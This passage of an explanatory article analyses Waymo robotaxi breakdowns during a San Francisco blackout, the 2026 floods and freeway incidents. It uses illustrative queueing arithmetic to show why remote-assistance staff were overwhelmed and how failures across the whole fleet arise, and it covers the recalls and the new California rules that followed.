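Cars waiting for an answer stood at intersections and added to the congestion. This probably led to more requests, since a car in a traffic jam encounters more situations it may need to ask about. The power failure also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Poor connections would have delayed questions and answers, but in its filing Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests.

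In its first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo stressed that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. At a hearing on 9 January, its representative conceded that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo initially treated the number of stops as confidential but disclosed it three weeks later. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, about two per car.

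More than 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so people had to retrieve a car at most about 63 times. Emergency workers moved two cars. Waymo says many things can cause a two-minute stop, including ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the trouble at dark signals. But the 96% doesn't show how badly the stops disrupted traffic, because it would include a car that blocked an intersection for an hour before driving away. The commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo's answer gave no durations.

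### Why the helpers fell behind

The average number of busy helpers is the rate of requests multiplied by the time each one takes. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds:

500 requests an hour × 30 seconds ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 4 helpers

Requests arrive at random, so the company needs some spare capacity. With eight helpers on duty, only about 7% of the cars would have to wait.

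If a power failure makes each car ask every five minutes, the number rises to

12,000 requests an hour × 30 seconds ÷ 3,600 seconds = 100 helpers

Now suppose the company has 20 helpers, far more than it needs on a normal day. Each request takes half a minute to answer, so the helpers together answer 40 a minute, and each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer only once every 25 minutes. A car that drives for four and a half minutes between requests would spend the other 20 and a half minutes stopped. At any moment, about 820 cars would be standing still, although none of them is broken.

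These figures are invented, and Waymo has not published how many assistants were working that evening. They show why a service can run smoothly for hours and then suddenly stop working. Reducing the number of questions is more practical than hiring enough people for the worst day, since in this example about 90 of the 100 assistants would have nothing to do the rest of the year.

### When caution makes things worse

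Waymo introduced its confirmation checks early on, when it had fewer cars. According to Axios, Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas said at a safety forum that the usual extra precaution had been counterproductive during the power failure. She concluded that Waymo needs to identify where and when the car should "trust its opinion and proceed", even without an answer.

Suppose the software would make a dangerous mistake at one dark signal in 10,000. Over 7,000 crossings, dropping the check would cause less than one such mistake on average, while keeping it could block intersections all over the city. On an ordinary day with one broken signal, the check is worth keeping because it takes a few seconds and blocks nobody.

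Waymo has made two main changes, according to its filing. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so staff can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

Both changes would help in another power failure. After an earthquake, though, cars would also request help with rubble, cracked roads and people directing traffic by hand, so an alert that counts only requests about dark signals would miss some of the surge. Counting all requests would be more useful. Nearby drivers may also behave less predictably in a disaster, so the software's assessments would deserve less trust.

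Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal that the power failure showed the need to regulate how companies use remote staff. In April 2026, California adopted rules that set training and qualification standards for remote staff.

### The floods of 2026

On 20 April 2026, four months after the power failure, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 miles an hour. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross but "proceeded at reduced speed", according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept the car into a creek, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods*.

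Waymo restricted its service the same day, and four days later its safety board decided to issue a recall. The recall, filed in early May, covered all 3,791 of its cars capable of driverless operation. The defect was that on faster roads a car might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle, and stopping on a fast road can be dangerous, but the software apparently had no water depth at which it treated stopping as safer.

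The interim remedy did not change that behaviour. Waymo adjusted its maps and weather controls to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

On 20 May, severe storms flooded streets in Midtown Atlanta, and another empty Waymo got stuck. By the next day, Waymo had paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, as well as in San Antonio, where it had not operated since late April. The regulatory filings describe restrictions on where and when the cars drove, although The Next Web presents the incident as the failure of a software patch. Atlanta is therefore better evidence against relying on those restrictions than against trying to make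 the software handle water. The restrictions concerned faster roads, so they may not have covered a street in Midtown.

The problem returned in San Francisco on 18 November. Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and reduced the number of its cars on the road, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked the flooded intersection of Oak and Cole Streets, and another became disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Waymo paused the service at about 11 am and had not resumed it by 3 pm.

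There seems to be no public filing of a final remedy, although Waymo may have improved its software without announcing it. As far as outsiders can tell, the company still depended mainly on keeping its cars away from deep water seven months after San Antonio.

### When rain outruns the warning

Pausing the fleet works only if the pause starts before the streets flood. In Atlanta, streets flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, according to The Next Web. Waymo's weather monitoring relies partly on those alerts.

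An alert can also come too late. Suppose a street floods 20 minutes after heavy rain begins. If the warning comes after 10 minutes, the company takes 5 to decide, and the farthest cars need 15 to reach a depot, the last cars arrive 10 minutes after the street floods. Parking at the nearest safe kerb would be faster, but the company would need to know which kerbs will stay dry. Warnings usually cover a wide area, while the water may collect at a single low intersection.

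Waymo could pause earlier, but it would lose many days of service. Suppose storms threaten a city on 40 days a year and flood its streets on four of them. Pausing on all 40 days would avoid every flood, but 36 of the pauses would be unnecessary. False alarms like these also make it hard to use a monitor inside the car.

The pause that began in the Bay Area at 4 am on 23 November was an easier decision. Waymo cited forecasts of a severe storm and unusually high tides, according to ABC News, and city officials had already asked people to avoid nonessential travel. Tides can be predicted long in advance, and a large storm system can usually be forecast days ahead, unlike a sudden downpour over one neighbourhood.

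The cars themselves could provide the missing warning. Waymo's maps record the road in three dimensions, so software could in principle estimate water depth by comparing the height of the waterline with the mapped height of the road beneath it. The first car to find deep water could stop and warn the others within seconds. That first car would still have to handle the water on its own, and the map would be wrong if the flood had washed away part of the road.

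### One event, many cars

Unlike a dazzled camera, the power failure and the floods each disrupted many cars at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars is stuck for one-thousandth of the time, so that on average one car is stuck at any moment. If the cars get stuck independently, the chance that ten or more are stuck at a given moment is about one in nine million. If one cause always stops the whole fleet together, the average is the same, but all 1,000 cars are stuck for nearly nine hours a year.

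Baidu has had the same problem as Waymo. In April 2026, an outage of its Apollo Go service in Wuhan, China, stopped more than a hundred driverless cars in traffic, according to The Next Web. A predictable event can also cause the problem, without any failure. On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars blocked intersections in San Francisco as crowds left the waterfront, even though the lights were working and the holiday's date was known in advance.

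Cars with the same software are also likely to make the same mistake. Three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California barred all Waymo cars from its freeways starting 11 November, and Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets. The company said there were no injuries or collisions in the construction closure. It had already recalled its cars in July because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through at speed. One cause, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), was that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

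The table compares a citywide event with a single car that stops because of a bird on its camera.

| | One car with a bird on its camera | Hundreds of cars in a power failure |
|---|---|---|
| Remote help | One assistant answers in perhaps half a minute | Requests pile up faster than staff can answer |
| Traffic | Other drivers go round the car | Stopped cars block one another and everyone else |
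| Passengers | The company sends another car | The other cars are stuck too |
| Recovery | One worker cleans or collects the car | Workers have to reach many cars through the same jam |

A laser usually belongs in the first column too, since one beam rarely reaches more than one car. Lightning could belong in either. Suppose a bright flash over a busy district disturbs the cameras of 50 cars, and all 50 ask for help at once. Eight assistants who spend 30 seconds on each car would need three and a half minutes to answer them all, but the flash would be over before anyone read the first question. Software should therefore check whether the picture has recovered before asking for help.

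The backups inside each car do little against this kind of event. A second type of sensor, for example, doesn't reduce the time a car waits for an answer when it asks for help. Crash statistics also show very little of the harm.

New Californian rules require companies to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override, according to the California DMV. Local officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The deadline covers only the instruction, and the cars could take much longer to leave in gridlock. A fleet also needs a safe default for when the phone network fails and the instruction can't reach the cars. Pulling over at the first suitable kerb would often be better than waiting in an intersection for an answer.

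Koopman wants companies to plan for surges in requests, and for hurricanes and earthquakes, before they happen. To rehearse part of this cheaply, a company could send its remote staff a thousand simulated requests in ten minutes and measure how long they take to answer the last one. A separate team would look after the real cars during the test.
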